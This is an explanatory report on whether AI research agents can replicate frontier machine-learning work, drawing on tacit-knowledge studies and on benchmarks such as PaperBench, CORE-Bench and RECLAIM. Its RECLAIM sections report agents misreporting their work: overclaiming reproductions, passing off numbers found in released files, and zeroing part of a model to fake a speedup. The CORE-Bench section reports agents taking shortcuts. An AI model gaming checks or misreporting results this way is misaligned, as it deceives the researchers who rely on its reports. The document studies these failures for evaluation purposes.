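# AI research agents and the tacit know-how needed to replicate frontier AI work

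## What replicating frontier work requires and what papers leave out

Replication in machine learning means obtaining a reported result again. A team can rerun the original researchers' released code, retrain the model, or reimplement the method from its published description. Much of the competition between AI developers consists of replication, in which followers try to match the few leading firms that have the most capable models. A follower's lag is how many months behind the leaders it is, and its capability gap is how much weaker its models are at a given time.

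The gap between leading AI firms and those trying to replicate their work is partly due to money and hardware, and partly to know-how. An experienced engineer at a leading firm can tell from an odd-looking curve that a training run has gone wrong, and roughly why. Papers teach very little of this skill. AI systems now write code and run experiments themselves, but it is disputed whether they can supply this know-how to firms short of experienced people.

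### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In pretraining, the long first run, thousands of processors pass an enormous body of text through the network. The network predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word), and an algorithm measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats for weeks or months. Post-training, which is usually smaller, then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems correctly. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to the international panel of scientists whose findings appear in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Some developers publish the finished parameters for anyone to download.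 Models released this way are called open-weight.

Before the long run starts, engineers have to choose the network's design, the mixture of text, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not itself learn, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters). They do this with many small experiments, often ablations, in which they change one component and leave the rest alone. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes a typical case in *SmolLM3*, its account of a small open model. The engineers wanted a version of attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words, that needed less memory. They trained a model of three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, found that this version performed as well as the standard one, and adopted it. Such comparisons need care because two runs of the same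 experiment differ a little even when only the random starting conditions change, and this seed variance can be larger than the effect an engineer is looking for.

Experiments cost more than the final training run they prepare for. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to things like trial runs, synthetic data and models that the firms never released. Computing costs are usually measured in GPU-hours, each being one hour of work by one AI processor. Experiments keep their processors less busy than final runs do, so the final run's share of the actual arithmetic is probably higher than its share of spending.

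### What a research agent is

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues with little or no human help. The model only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, runs the commands in that text, returns the output, stores a memory of the work, and enforces a budget and stopping rules. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) uses a plain version of this setup to test whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers. Its agent receives a paper's source text, links to whatever the authors released and one result to reproduce. It works in a command shell, requests processors from a cluster, decides how to use a fixed allowance of GPU-hours, and finishes with a report of what it ran and measured. Evaluators often express the ability of such systems as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks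 that the model completes half the time.

### Tacit know-how and codified knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made tacit knowledge a subject of its own. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave the examples of riding a bicycle and swimming, which he knew how to do without being able to say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. For AI firms, tacit know-how is skill that people acquire by doing the work and that nobody has written down fully enough for someone else to follow. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code, configuration files or instructions that another person or a machine can use. This definition of tacit know-how makes no distinction between what people cannot write down and what they could but have not, though the difference is important.

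The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists' attempts to replicate a device that depends on such skill. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, along with people at five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded in building the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff, and one visit was often not enough.

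Part of the trouble was that the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them, so they could not have written complete instructions. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine them that precisely found it impossible, but an American group built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

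### Secret facts, omitted details and judgement

A follower trying to match a leader's model may lack three things, and they call for different remedies.

A secret fact is one that the leading lab has written down but does not share. GPT-2 is an early example. When OpenAI announced the language model in 2019, it withheld data and other information on security grounds, and other groups began trying to reproduce the results without them, as Raff (2019) noted at the time in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*.

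An omitted detail is something researchers could have stated in a paper but left out because they had no room, thought it obvious or did not realise it mattered. An ordinary example is the amount of computing an experiment used. Salunkhe and colleagues needed this figure for 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They could take it directly from 20 of the papers and had to estimate it for the other 80. Omitted details are only partly tacit, because someone remembers them or has them in a notebook, and asking the right person can recover them.

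A team trying to replicate a result can have all the facts and still lack judgement, which people gain only by running experiments. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's long guide to training language models, points out that published reports leave out the loss spikes, the debugging at two in the morning, and a subtle bug in the code that splits a model's calculations across processors. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the error partway through a run. An engineer who sees one has to decide whether to wait, restart from a saved copy or look for bad data, and the error curve alone is seldom enough to tell which is right. Tunstall, who helped write the guide, says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

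A later case from physics illustrates this kind of judgement. For about twenty years a Moscow group had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die down exceptionally slowly, and no laboratory in the West could match the measurement. A Glasgow group managed it in 1999, after an exchange of visits that Collins (2000) described in detail in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*. The Glasgow physicists mostly learned patience from their Russian visitor. They would have accepted the number after a morning of identical readings, but he went on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. He also pumped air out of the chamber for half as long as they did, because most of what an exploratory run could teach did not require the best vacuum. None of this was secret, but nobody had thought to put it in a paper.

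Collins sorts tacit knowledge differently, into five kinds. One, concealed knowledge, covers both the tricks a scientist hides and the tricks a journal has no space for. For a firm trying to catch up, these are better kept apart, because secret facts are not tacit and a leader can go on guarding them, while nobody is guarding an omitted detail. The other four kinds are things an expert does not think to mention, things that can be shown only by pointing, things an expert does without knowing that they matter, and abilities nobody can explain, such as speaking one's native language. These four range from omitted detail to judgement, with no sharp border between the two.

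### How common omission is

Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, measured how often machine learning papers give enough information to replicate their results. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the original code. Raff counted an attempt as a success if the new code confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims, allowing for small numerical differences. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. The slowest took four and a half years of on-and-off work.

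Raff did not log why replications failed, but recalled four usual reasons: unclear notation, a missing step, mathematics left for the reader to derive, and missing hyperparameters or similar "minor" details that made a big difference. Papers that stated their hyperparameters were significantly easier to replicate. Raff also emailed the authors for 50 papers. When they answered, 22 of 26 replications succeeded; when they did not, 1 of 24 did. Raff acknowledges that an answer may also have encouraged persistence, so the information in the emails may not explain the whole difference. Still, an email could apparently supply much of what was missing, which suggests that it was omitted detail more than judgement.

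These figures are dated and come from one person, Raff, who chose papers out of interest and did all the work before language models could write useful code. They also don't cover frontier training. Raff never replicated a paper that needed a cluster of machines, despite having access to one, and suspected that such papers left out details about networking and scheduling but couldn't confirm it.

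AI studies are easier to reproduce when their code is released. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited studies, spending up to 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that came with code and data, but only 33% of those that came with data alone. The sample is very small, and its papers date from 2012 to 2016. Salunkhe and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers and found that only a third had released code, data and trained parameters.

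### The claim for agents

On the optimistic view, research agents can make up for much of what papers leave out. Their models were trained on the field's papers, code, bug reports, forum arguments and guides like Hugging Face's. A detail missing from one paper often appears elsewhere in that material, and no human engineer has read all of it. Where the material has gaps, trial and error can replace experience. A veteran knows which five settings to try first, but an agent that can try fifty overnight may not need to know. Agents also leave a record of everything they do. The Glasgow physicists had to stand beside their visitor for a week because his skill was in his hands and habits. An agent's commands, configuration files and logs stay on disk, and anyone with the files can run them again. On this view, the agent's know-how is written down from the start, and anyone trying to replicate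 the work can copy it like any other software.

Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI, one of the leading labs. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams there used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance has dropped during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers take these problems to coding agents instead. The evidence is partly anecdotal, and OpenAI's agents can consult internal code that labs trying to catch up don't have, but this is the kind of help people used to get from someone more experienced.

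A follower also knows that the work can be done, which the pioneer did not. A physicist told Collins that nobody would believe a helium-neon laser could work, because starting one takes so much patience, but that "once you know it will go you can do it". Denain and Wu apply a similar argument to spending. If most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a firm that learns the answer second-hand should skip much of that spending and put a larger share of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that prediction and Z.ai's do not, so the evidence from three companies doesn't settle the question.

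### The claim against them

The opposing argument is that a leading firm's decisive knowledge is unpublished, so it is missing from the training data of any model that a follower can use. The published literature also has gaps. According to an essay on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with philosophy and AI, a model that trains on the scientific literature may learn what worked without the full story of why and how.

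Some faults appear only at scale, when thousands of processors have to exchange data without error or when a run has been going for weeks. A one-hour experiment on a small model will not show them, and nobody can afford fifty trials when each one costs millions of dollars. On this argument, the remaining know-how comes from large runs, where trial and error is expensive.

Finally, the leading companies also have agents, and theirs are better. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop with people from frontier AI companies, government and universities, found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. It also says the companies' researchers have an advantage because they know their models' strengths and weaknesses well, and because the models' developers naturally tailor them to AI research, the work they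 know best. If agents speed up leaders as much as followers, know-how becomes easier for everyone to acquire, but the lag may not shrink.

How hard it is for AI agents to replicate frontier work depends largely on which kind of knowledge they mostly lack. If it is omitted detail, they should be able to recover it through wide reading and small trials. If it is secret facts, they have to rediscover them, which is closer to original research than to replication. If it is judgement, the main question is whether practice on small runs carries over to large ones.

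### The steps of the job

OpenAI describes its own research as a sequence in which people design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and merge the winning ideas into a main training run. A failure anywhere can hold up the rest. The company sorts its agents' work with a list of tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A follower's job has much the same parts, except that the leader has already done some of the deciding. The steps follow in roughly this order:

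1. Choose the result to match and collect everything public about it, including papers, code, released models and their outputs.
2. Rebuild the method as working code, guessing or testing whatever the description omits.
3. Run small experiments and debug them until they behave as the description implies they should.
4. Look for the methods that the leader has not published, by inference from its models or by fresh search.
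5. Scale up to a full training run, watch it, and repair it while it is going.
6. Check that the new result really matches the old one, with enough runs to rule out seed variance.
7. Record what worked, so that the next attempt starts from there.

In practice, engineers who find a fault at full scale go back to small experiments. If a result fails the final check, they may have to go all the way back to the paper.

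## Rebuilding a published method from its paper

After collecting everything public about a result, a follower has to write code that runs and reproduces the published number. How much it must work out for itself depends on what the original researchers released. Salunkhe and colleagues sort papers into three levels on this basis.

At the Run level, the researchers released their code, data and trained parameters, so a replicating team only has to run them. At the Retrain level, the trained parameters are missing, so the team has to train the model before measuring anything. At the Reimplement level, the datasets are still public but the code is missing, so the team has to write it from the paper's description of the method. About a third of the NeurIPS 2025 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues sorted belong at Run, 44% at Retrain and 13% at Reimplement. The rest contained no experiment or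 depended on something outsiders cannot get.

The less of the original work a team has, the more it depends on unwritten knowledge. Code is the fullest record of a method, because a script with a missing step usually does not run. It specifies the order of operations, the starting values, how the data are divided and dozens of default settings that the researchers may never have thought of as choices. A team with both the code and the trained parameters still has to work out which versions of the software libraries work together and which saved copy of the model produced the number in the paper. Without the parameters, it also has to judge whether its own training run is healthy and how far two runs should differ by chance. Without the code, it has to make all those default choices again, and its mistakes are hard to see because a network with one wrong step often still trains, only somewhat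 worse, so nobody looks for the fault until someone suspects the code.

A follower copying a leader's model is usually worse off than a team at the Reimplement level, because leaders seldom release their training data.

### PaperBench and the scores since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI researchers published *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test of the Reimplement level that developers still use. Agents must replicate from scratch 20 prominent papers from ICML 2024, another leading machine learning conference. The agent may browse the web but may not look at the original code. It must submit its own code with a single script that regenerates the results. The researchers then run that script on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to spot a number that the agent merely typed in.

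Grading is the laborious part. For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors spent several weeks breaking the replication down into a tree of small requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. These cover whether the code looks right, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent meets. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 an attempt. Measured against human graders, it had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing scored 0.49.

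The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 13.2%, and the other models stayed below 10%. Models other than Claude often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes of an allowed twelve hours. When Starace and colleagues changed the harness so that agents could not stop early, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, so scores depend substantially on the harness.

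Eight people who had a machine learning PhD or were working towards one tried to replicate four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. On three of those papers, the best human attempt averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first because it writes code quickly, but it barely improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The sample is small, and the comparison is between the best of three human attempts and a typical o1 attempt. The people could also use AI assistants.

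Current models score much higher, though the highest scores come from an easier, cheaper variant of Starace and colleagues' test, in which the judge reads the code and nobody runs it. In 2025 o1 scored 43.4% on that variant. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), published in November by a group of Chinese institutions including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports scores of 95.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, 94.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. All six models in its comparison scored at least 83%, including the group's own, which was trained partly on paper-reproduction tasks.

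Scores for writing plausible code from a paper have roughly doubled in a year and a half and have little room left to rise. Some of the gain may come from memory, because most of the 20 papers have had their code online since 2024, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might learn it in training. The judge model also changed. More importantly, code that reads well may not work. For o1, scores on the code-only variant correlated only weakly (0.48) with scores on the full test.

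On the full test, where the code has to run, progress looks slower. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, and GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. With the original PaperBench harnesses, both averaged between 19% and 23%, about where Claude had been a year earlier. With a new harness designed to keep an agent on track through a long project, they reached 30.5% and 33.7%. Neither was among the strongest models of the time, so these scores are a lower bound on what agents could do in 2026.

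PaperBench also requires less know-how than real replication, because each paper comes with a sheet of clarifications from its authors on points they had left vague. Raff had to email people for those answers and often got no reply.

Newer evidence on the strongest models comes mostly from other sciences. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from the company UniPat AI, consists of 93 reproduction tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, each of which requires specialised simulation software. The evaluators rerun every submission from scratch and grade only what the rerun produces. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models at the time, earned 59% of the available points on average but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks. None of the ten agents tested could fully reproduce 71 of them. Agents typically built and ran a reasonable simulation but failed to show that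 its output supported the paper's claim. The models are weaker in these fields than in machine learning, so the figures probably understate how well the same agents could reproduce a machine learning paper.

### When the code comes with the paper

CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, covers the case where the original researchers' code is available and known to run. The agent gets the code, the data and a short description file, and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. The test is effectively solved. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top agent now solves all 39 tasks in a corrected set and that the next four tie at 97.4%. On a second set drawn mostly from physics, engineering and economics, two agents scored 100%.

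Once agents could finish nearly every task, the researchers read the agents' logs and found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 15 of the original 45 tasks. Agents could solve another 20 by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a results file that the original researchers had left in the folder. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to expose either problem. Scores stayed high after the repairs, so shortcuts do not explain them.

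Harnesses made a large difference here too. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's own coding tool and 51.3% in the harness that came with the test. Nadgir and colleagues examined 56 failures and found that the most common cause, in 18 cases, was computing the wrong quantity. In 14 cases, the agent ran out of time while trying one fix after another.

They also ran a small randomised experiment with people. On 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences, people working with an agent took about half as long as people working alone. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the solo sessions reached the three-hour limit unfinished and none of the sessions with an agent did. Rerunning code that someone else has already made to run now takes a follower very little effort.

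### RECLAIM

For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues used papers as their authors had released them, including those without code. The 100 papers, all from NeurIPS 2025, are split almost equally among the three levels.

Before any agent started, the researchers chose one result from each paper as the target. They picked the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim, so that agents would not have to train the paper's largest model. For SharpZO, a method for adapting image-recognition models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs. The agent is given the metric, the target value and what it applies to, but has to work out from the paper which settings produce that result. For 62 of the papers, the agent's result has to be within the margin given in the paper, or within 5% if none is given. For most of the others, it has to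 beat a baseline or clear a threshold. Agents get 8, 32 or 96 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours per paper, which is generous compared with the researchers' own estimate of what is needed.

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction. It worked from logs and output files, traced each number to the command that produced it, and treated the agent's own report as unproven. Any serious breach, such as copying the number from the paper, reduced the score to zero. Three people also graded the runs, with one person grading each run without seeing the model's verdict. Their verdicts agreed with the model's about as well as the PaperBench judge's did with those of its human graders.

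Four agents tried each paper once, and the graders confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts.

| Agent (developer) | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | Share of GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 41% | 27% | 12% | 26% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 26% | 27% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 15% | 18% | 6% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (MiniMax) | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

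Across all four agents, the success rate was 23% at Run, 22% at Retrain and 10% at Reimplement. Removing the trained parameters made little difference, at least for experiments this small, but removing the code cut the success rate by more than half. The best rate at each level fell steadily, from 41% to 27% to 15%, but DeepSeek's was the only agent whose own rate did.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the results describe what a firm gets from cheaper agents, three of which it can download and run on its own machines. The leading companies' best agents would very likely do better, but how much better is hard to guess. The Run level resembles CORE-Bench, which stronger agents have solved, but CORE-Bench contains only papers whose code somebody had already got running in a prepared package. In RECLAIM the agents had to install whatever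 the authors had released on a cluster with unusual processors, for which some standard packages do not exist, and find the right settings. Because the two tests used different agents, comparing them cannot separate the effect of the models from the effect of the tasks.

Partial reproduction was much easier than full reproduction. At the Retrain level, Muse Spark 1.2 earned at least a "partial" verdict on 23 of 33 papers, DeepSeek's agent on 22, and MiniMax's on 9, but each agent fully reproduced only 5 to 9. GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern in *PAPERBENCHX*, so it is unlikely to be limited to weak models.

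Agents also gave up with most of their budget unused. Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU-hours on average. On the papers with the largest allowance, 96 GPU-hours, agents used about 6% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. MiniMax's agent trained a model to 39% accuracy against a target of about 46%. It estimated that another full experiment would take about two GPU-hours and noted that it had 31 left, but it reported the 39% anyway. Agents that used more of their allowance did succeed more often, though this may only be because a run that is going well has more to use it on. In 2025 o1 stopped improving after an hour, and the Glasgow physicists who copied the Moscow sapphire measurements had to learn patience from their visitor. Lack of persistence seems to be as common a problem for agents as lack of knowledge.

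### One task from paper to verdict

One of the Run-level papers proposes LayerNorm Scaling, a small change to how a language model rescales the numbers that pass between its layers. According to the paper, a 130-million-parameter model with this change reaches a perplexity of 25.76 on unseen text, against 26.73 with the ordinary design. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. DeepSeek's agent had eight GPU-hours to reach the target of 25.76.

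The agent downloaded the released code, found library versions that suited the cluster and tried to build a tiny version of the model. The program crashed because it used a variable before giving it a value. The agent then compared the released file with an older copy that the authors had submitted to the conference's reviewers. Between the two versions, someone had renamed the new method, LayerNorm Scaling, from "cod" to "LNS". But another line converted the user's choice to lower case, so the program compared "lns" with "LNS", found no match and skipped the method. Anyone who followed the authors' instructions would therefore not have been using LayerNorm Scaling.

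The agent corrected the two comparisons. Before training, it fed the same input to a model with the method and a model without it, and confirmed that their outputs differed. It then trained the model with the method for 20,000 steps, which took about three GPU-hours, and trained the ordinary design for comparison. It measured 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without. It disclosed the code change in its report and stopped after 52 rounds of commands and 6.2 GPU-hours.

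The grading model gave the run an 8, which counts as a reproduction. The measured 24.93 is within about 3% of the target, and the grader judged that the agent had properly disclosed the repair and checked it against the authors' older copy. It noted as a minor deviation that the agent had trained each model only once and that the gap between the models was narrower than in the paper.

The verdict gave that deviation too little weight. The method beats the ordinary design by 0.97 in the paper but by 0.14 in the agent's runs. With a single run of each model, a difference of 0.14 may be only seed variance. The agent matched the number the researchers had fixed, but it produced only weak evidence that the method works, which is what others would want to know before adopting it.

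Most of what the agent did well was ordinary good engineering. It did not know the authors' mistake in advance and had no one to ask. It ran a cheap test first, looked for a second version of the file when the first one failed, and checked that its repair had an effect before spending any money.

### What a reproduction costs

The 396 attempts that started cost $4,835 in all, an average of $12.21 each. Since 73 succeeded, the cost per confirmed reproduction was about $66. The agents used 1,888 GPU-hours, which the researchers priced at $2 each, so GPU time made up $3,776, or 78%, of the total. The agents' text generation accounted for the rest. For DeepSeek's agent, generating text for all 100 papers cost only about $15.

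Counting failed attempts, DeepSeek's agent cost about $50 per successful reproduction, MiniMax's $61 and the other two $80 each. MiniMax's agent succeeded least often but was still the second cheapest per success because each attempt cost only about $6. A firm with many papers to reproduce might reasonably choose it if the firm could tell which runs had succeeded.

The agents' own reports are a poor guide to whether a reproduction succeeded. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax's agent claimed 43 and achieved 10, while DeepSeek's claimed 19 and achieved 27. Nadgir and colleagues found similar underconfidence on CORE-Bench, where agents solved 93% of the tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The organisers of a 2026 challenge to reproduce ICML papers told their model judge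 to distrust the agents' self-assessments. The $66 does not include grading, so a follower would also have to pay for an independent check of every attempt, including the failures.

The price also applies only to small experiments, because Salunkhe and colleagues excluded anything above 96 GPU-hours and chose the cheapest version of each claim. A single test at the scale of a frontier model can cost more than their entire study.

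Still, the agents left about 8,300 of the 10,200 GPU-hours unused, worth some $16,600 at the same price. The budget would have allowed them to keep working, and a harness that pushes agents to continue might raise the success rate at little cost, or it might only increase spending. When Starace and colleagues forced their agents to work until the time limit, o1's score rose and Claude's fell.

### What the successful runs did differently

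Successful runs mostly used the original researchers' main program when there was one. Salunkhe and colleagues record this for 58 of the 73 successes (79%), compared with 160 of 299 classified failures (54%). Agents in the successful runs changed released code only when they had to, disclosed the change, and showed that it did not affect what they were measuring. When they had to rebuild part of a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using their GPU-hours.

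By reading the code, Muse Spark 1.2 found and fixed a bug in the released program for TAMI, a method that predicts links in a network that changes over time. The paper uses a setting of 0.9. The program accepts that setting from the user but never passes it on, so the model trains with 0.5, without an error or warning. After the fix, the agent trained the model five times from different random starts. All five results fell between 98.88 and 98.92, against the paper's 98.89, and the grader gave the run a 10.

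Small trial runs before the real one, which engineers recommend to beginners, distinguished successes from failures less clearly. They appear in 45 of the 73 successes (62%) and 148 of the 299 failures (49%). A trial run shows that a program works from start to finish, but the program may still compute the wrong thing.

Salunkhe and colleagues gave every agent, including those that failed, written instructions covering these habits, but many agents did not follow them. The instructions included "RUN THE AUTHORS' ENTRYPOINT, DON'T PORT IT", where the entry point is the main program. They also included a warning that a rebuilt method is worth something only if the agent can check it against something the authors published.

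### Missing craft, carelessness and gaps in the paper

After grading, Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read each transcript and name the main thing that went wrong. The counts below combine the two agents with the lowest average grades, MiniMax's and Alibaba's, and the two with the highest, DeepSeek's and Meta's.

| Main failure | All runs | Two weaker agents | Two stronger agents |
|---|---|---|---|
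| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 | 23 | 53 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part of it | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or split | 38 | 17 | 21 |
| Ended before producing a number | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| Lost most of the run to installation problems | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 | 6 | 7 |
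| Reported a number found in the released files | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In a rough sorting of these 300 cases, one is graded a success and the other 299 are failures.

Carelessness is the largest group, with 131 runs, if the word also covers cutting corners. In these runs the agent skipped the check, ran a different experiment, never launched one, or passed off a number from the files as its result. The plainest case is an agent from Alibaba that was trying to reproduce the 3.25% error of a route-planning method with one option switched off. The authors' program had a bug that turned the option on even when the user typed "False". The agent noticed the bug and described it correctly, but in the next round it wrote that the switched-off version was "exactly what I'm running", then reported 2.86% as a reproduction. The 2.86% matches the paper's figure for the option switched on.

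In a less innocent case, MiniMax's agent had to show that a simplification makes a language model faster. The faithful version was not fast enough, so the agent replaced part of the model with zeros. This made the model faster, but the grader disqualified the run.

Skipping the check is hard to classify as either carelessness or missing craft. On one paper, MiniMax's agent rebuilt the standard method that the paper improves on and got 54.2% accuracy, compared with the published 61.4%. It recorded both numbers, then built the improvement on its faulty copy and finished at 40.8% against a target of 65.9%. An experienced engineer would have stopped at the first gap, because results built on a broken baseline mean little. The agent had the numbers and the written rule but lacked the unease a person would feel at a seven-point gap.

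Most of the 55 runs that were lost to installation problems or ended before producing a number probably failed because the agents lacked craft in the narrower sense, the practical skill of getting difficult software to run. The unusual processors caused some of these failures. DeepSeek's agent encountered the same missing packages as MiniMax's, but rebuilt one of them from its source code and continued. In the whole study, it lost one run to installation problems, while MiniMax's agent lost 11.

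Gaps in the paper are harder to count because they can cause many kinds of error. They show most clearly in the runs that measured the wrong thing. For seven papers, the settings file or description released with the model contradicts the paper, so an agent that trusts the release measures something else. A careful agent could notice the contradiction, but in some cases only the authors know which version they used.

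Some failures combine all three. On a Reimplement-level paper about training compressed networks, Muse Spark 1.2 coded the published update rule and got 11.8% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Its code multiplied each update by the learning rate twice, either because the paper's notation reads that way or because the agent misread it. An expert would probably have questioned the doubled factor. The agent instead switched to a standard training algorithm, the conventional approach that the paper argues against. It reached 89.3% and reported that it had beaten the paper's 79.0%.

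The two stronger agents made some of these mistakes less often than the two weaker ones. Unchecked rebuilding fell from 43 cases to 20, installation failures from 19 to 5, and runs that ended without a number from 25 to 6. Running the wrong experiment also declined, but by less. Measuring the wrong model or data did not decline (17 cases to 21), as one would expect if the fault lies partly in what the authors released. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, and one agent's odd habit can change a count. Meta's agent alone accounts for 15 of the 21 cases of measuring the wrong model or data.

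If the pattern holds, better models should remove much of the carelessness and most of the installation trouble, and followers will get those gains by switching to a newer agent. Contradictions between a paper and its release will remain until somebody asks the authors or tests both versions. Testing both is usually easier for experiments of this size, since each attempt costs a few dollars.

The number of runs that carried out the right experiment but missed the target rose from 23 in the weaker pair to 53 in the stronger pair. This is partly progress, since an agent can only fail this way after getting past every other obstacle, but it leaves many failures that can't be traced to a cause. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, the authors may have left out a detail or reported a lucky run, or the hardware and random starting conditions may have changed the result. Salunkhe and colleagues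 acknowledge that telling these causes apart would require people to replicate the same papers on the same machines, which their study did not include.

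## Running and debugging experiments

In 76 of the RECLAIM runs, the agent carried out the right experiment and still missed the target. In machine learning, debugging this kind of failure depends heavily on experience.

Most software stops when it fails, and the computer prints the line where it stopped. A faulty training run usually carries on, and the engineer sees only a somewhat worse number, which could come from the data, the network, the learning rate, the code that divides the work between processors, or chance. People who have trained many models know what to suspect first because they have seen similar training curves before.

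### A loss that stops falling

Suppose an engineer is training a small language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The loss starts near 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000, which is the loss of a model that gives every token equal probability. Within minutes it drops to about 7.5, then stays there for the next hour.

When a language model's training loss is stuck at roughly 7.5, a beginner might lower the learning rate and wait another day. An experienced engineer would recognise this as the loss of a model that has learned how common each token is but makes no use of the preceding words. Something is probably preventing the model from using the context to make its predictions. Recognising this takes judgement, although an engineer could write this particular rule down in a sentence.

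The engineer then trains the model repeatedly on one small batch of data, say eight passages. A working model memorises them in a few hundred steps, and its loss falls almost to zero. If the model can't memorise them, the fault is in the network, the loss calculation or the rule for updating the parameters. Here it does, so the engineer turns to the data and the settings of the full run. This test is pure procedure, and it gives a yes-or-no result in a minute or two.

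The engineer next prints the typical size of the gradients in every layer. Gradients determine the direction and size of each parameter's correction. Zeros mean that no correction is reaching a layer, and enormous values mean that training is unstable. Printing these values is routine, but deciding whether a middling value is normal for this network takes experience or the records of a healthy run. In this case the gradients look ordinary.

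The engineer now turns a batch of token numbers back into text and reads it. The model is meant to predict the target, which should be the input shifted by one token. Instead, the input is a recipe and the target is part of a court ruling. The mistake is obvious to anyone who reads both, but the inputs look normal on their own, so the engineer has to think to check the targets. The small-batch test missed the mistake because a network can memorise eight examples even when their targets are wrong.

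To find out how this happened, the engineer bisects the 32 changes that colleagues have made to the code since the last healthy run. The engineer tests the version halfway through, checks whether its loss falls below 7.5, discards the half that can't contain the fault and repeats. After five tests, the engineer finds the faulty change, which shuffles the inputs but not the targets. Bisecting is also a procedure, and standard programming tools can automate it if someone supplies a test.

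After the repair, the engineer reruns the experiment and compares the new curve with the old healthy one. Rerunning only requires following a procedure, but when the curves nearly match, the engineer must judge whether the remaining difference is seed variance or a smaller fault that the large one was hiding.

*MLToolBench* (2026) packages many of these middle steps into 67 diagnostic tools that agents can use to inspect data, check code and look for trends and plateaus in training curves. Each tool comes from an agent's failed attempt. The developers identify the evidence the agent lacked, write a tool that supplies it and rerun the task, keeping the tool if the agent gets past the failure. The tools therefore capture some debugging know-how in code, but the agent still has to decide which tool to use and what to change afterwards.

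### Agents on broken code

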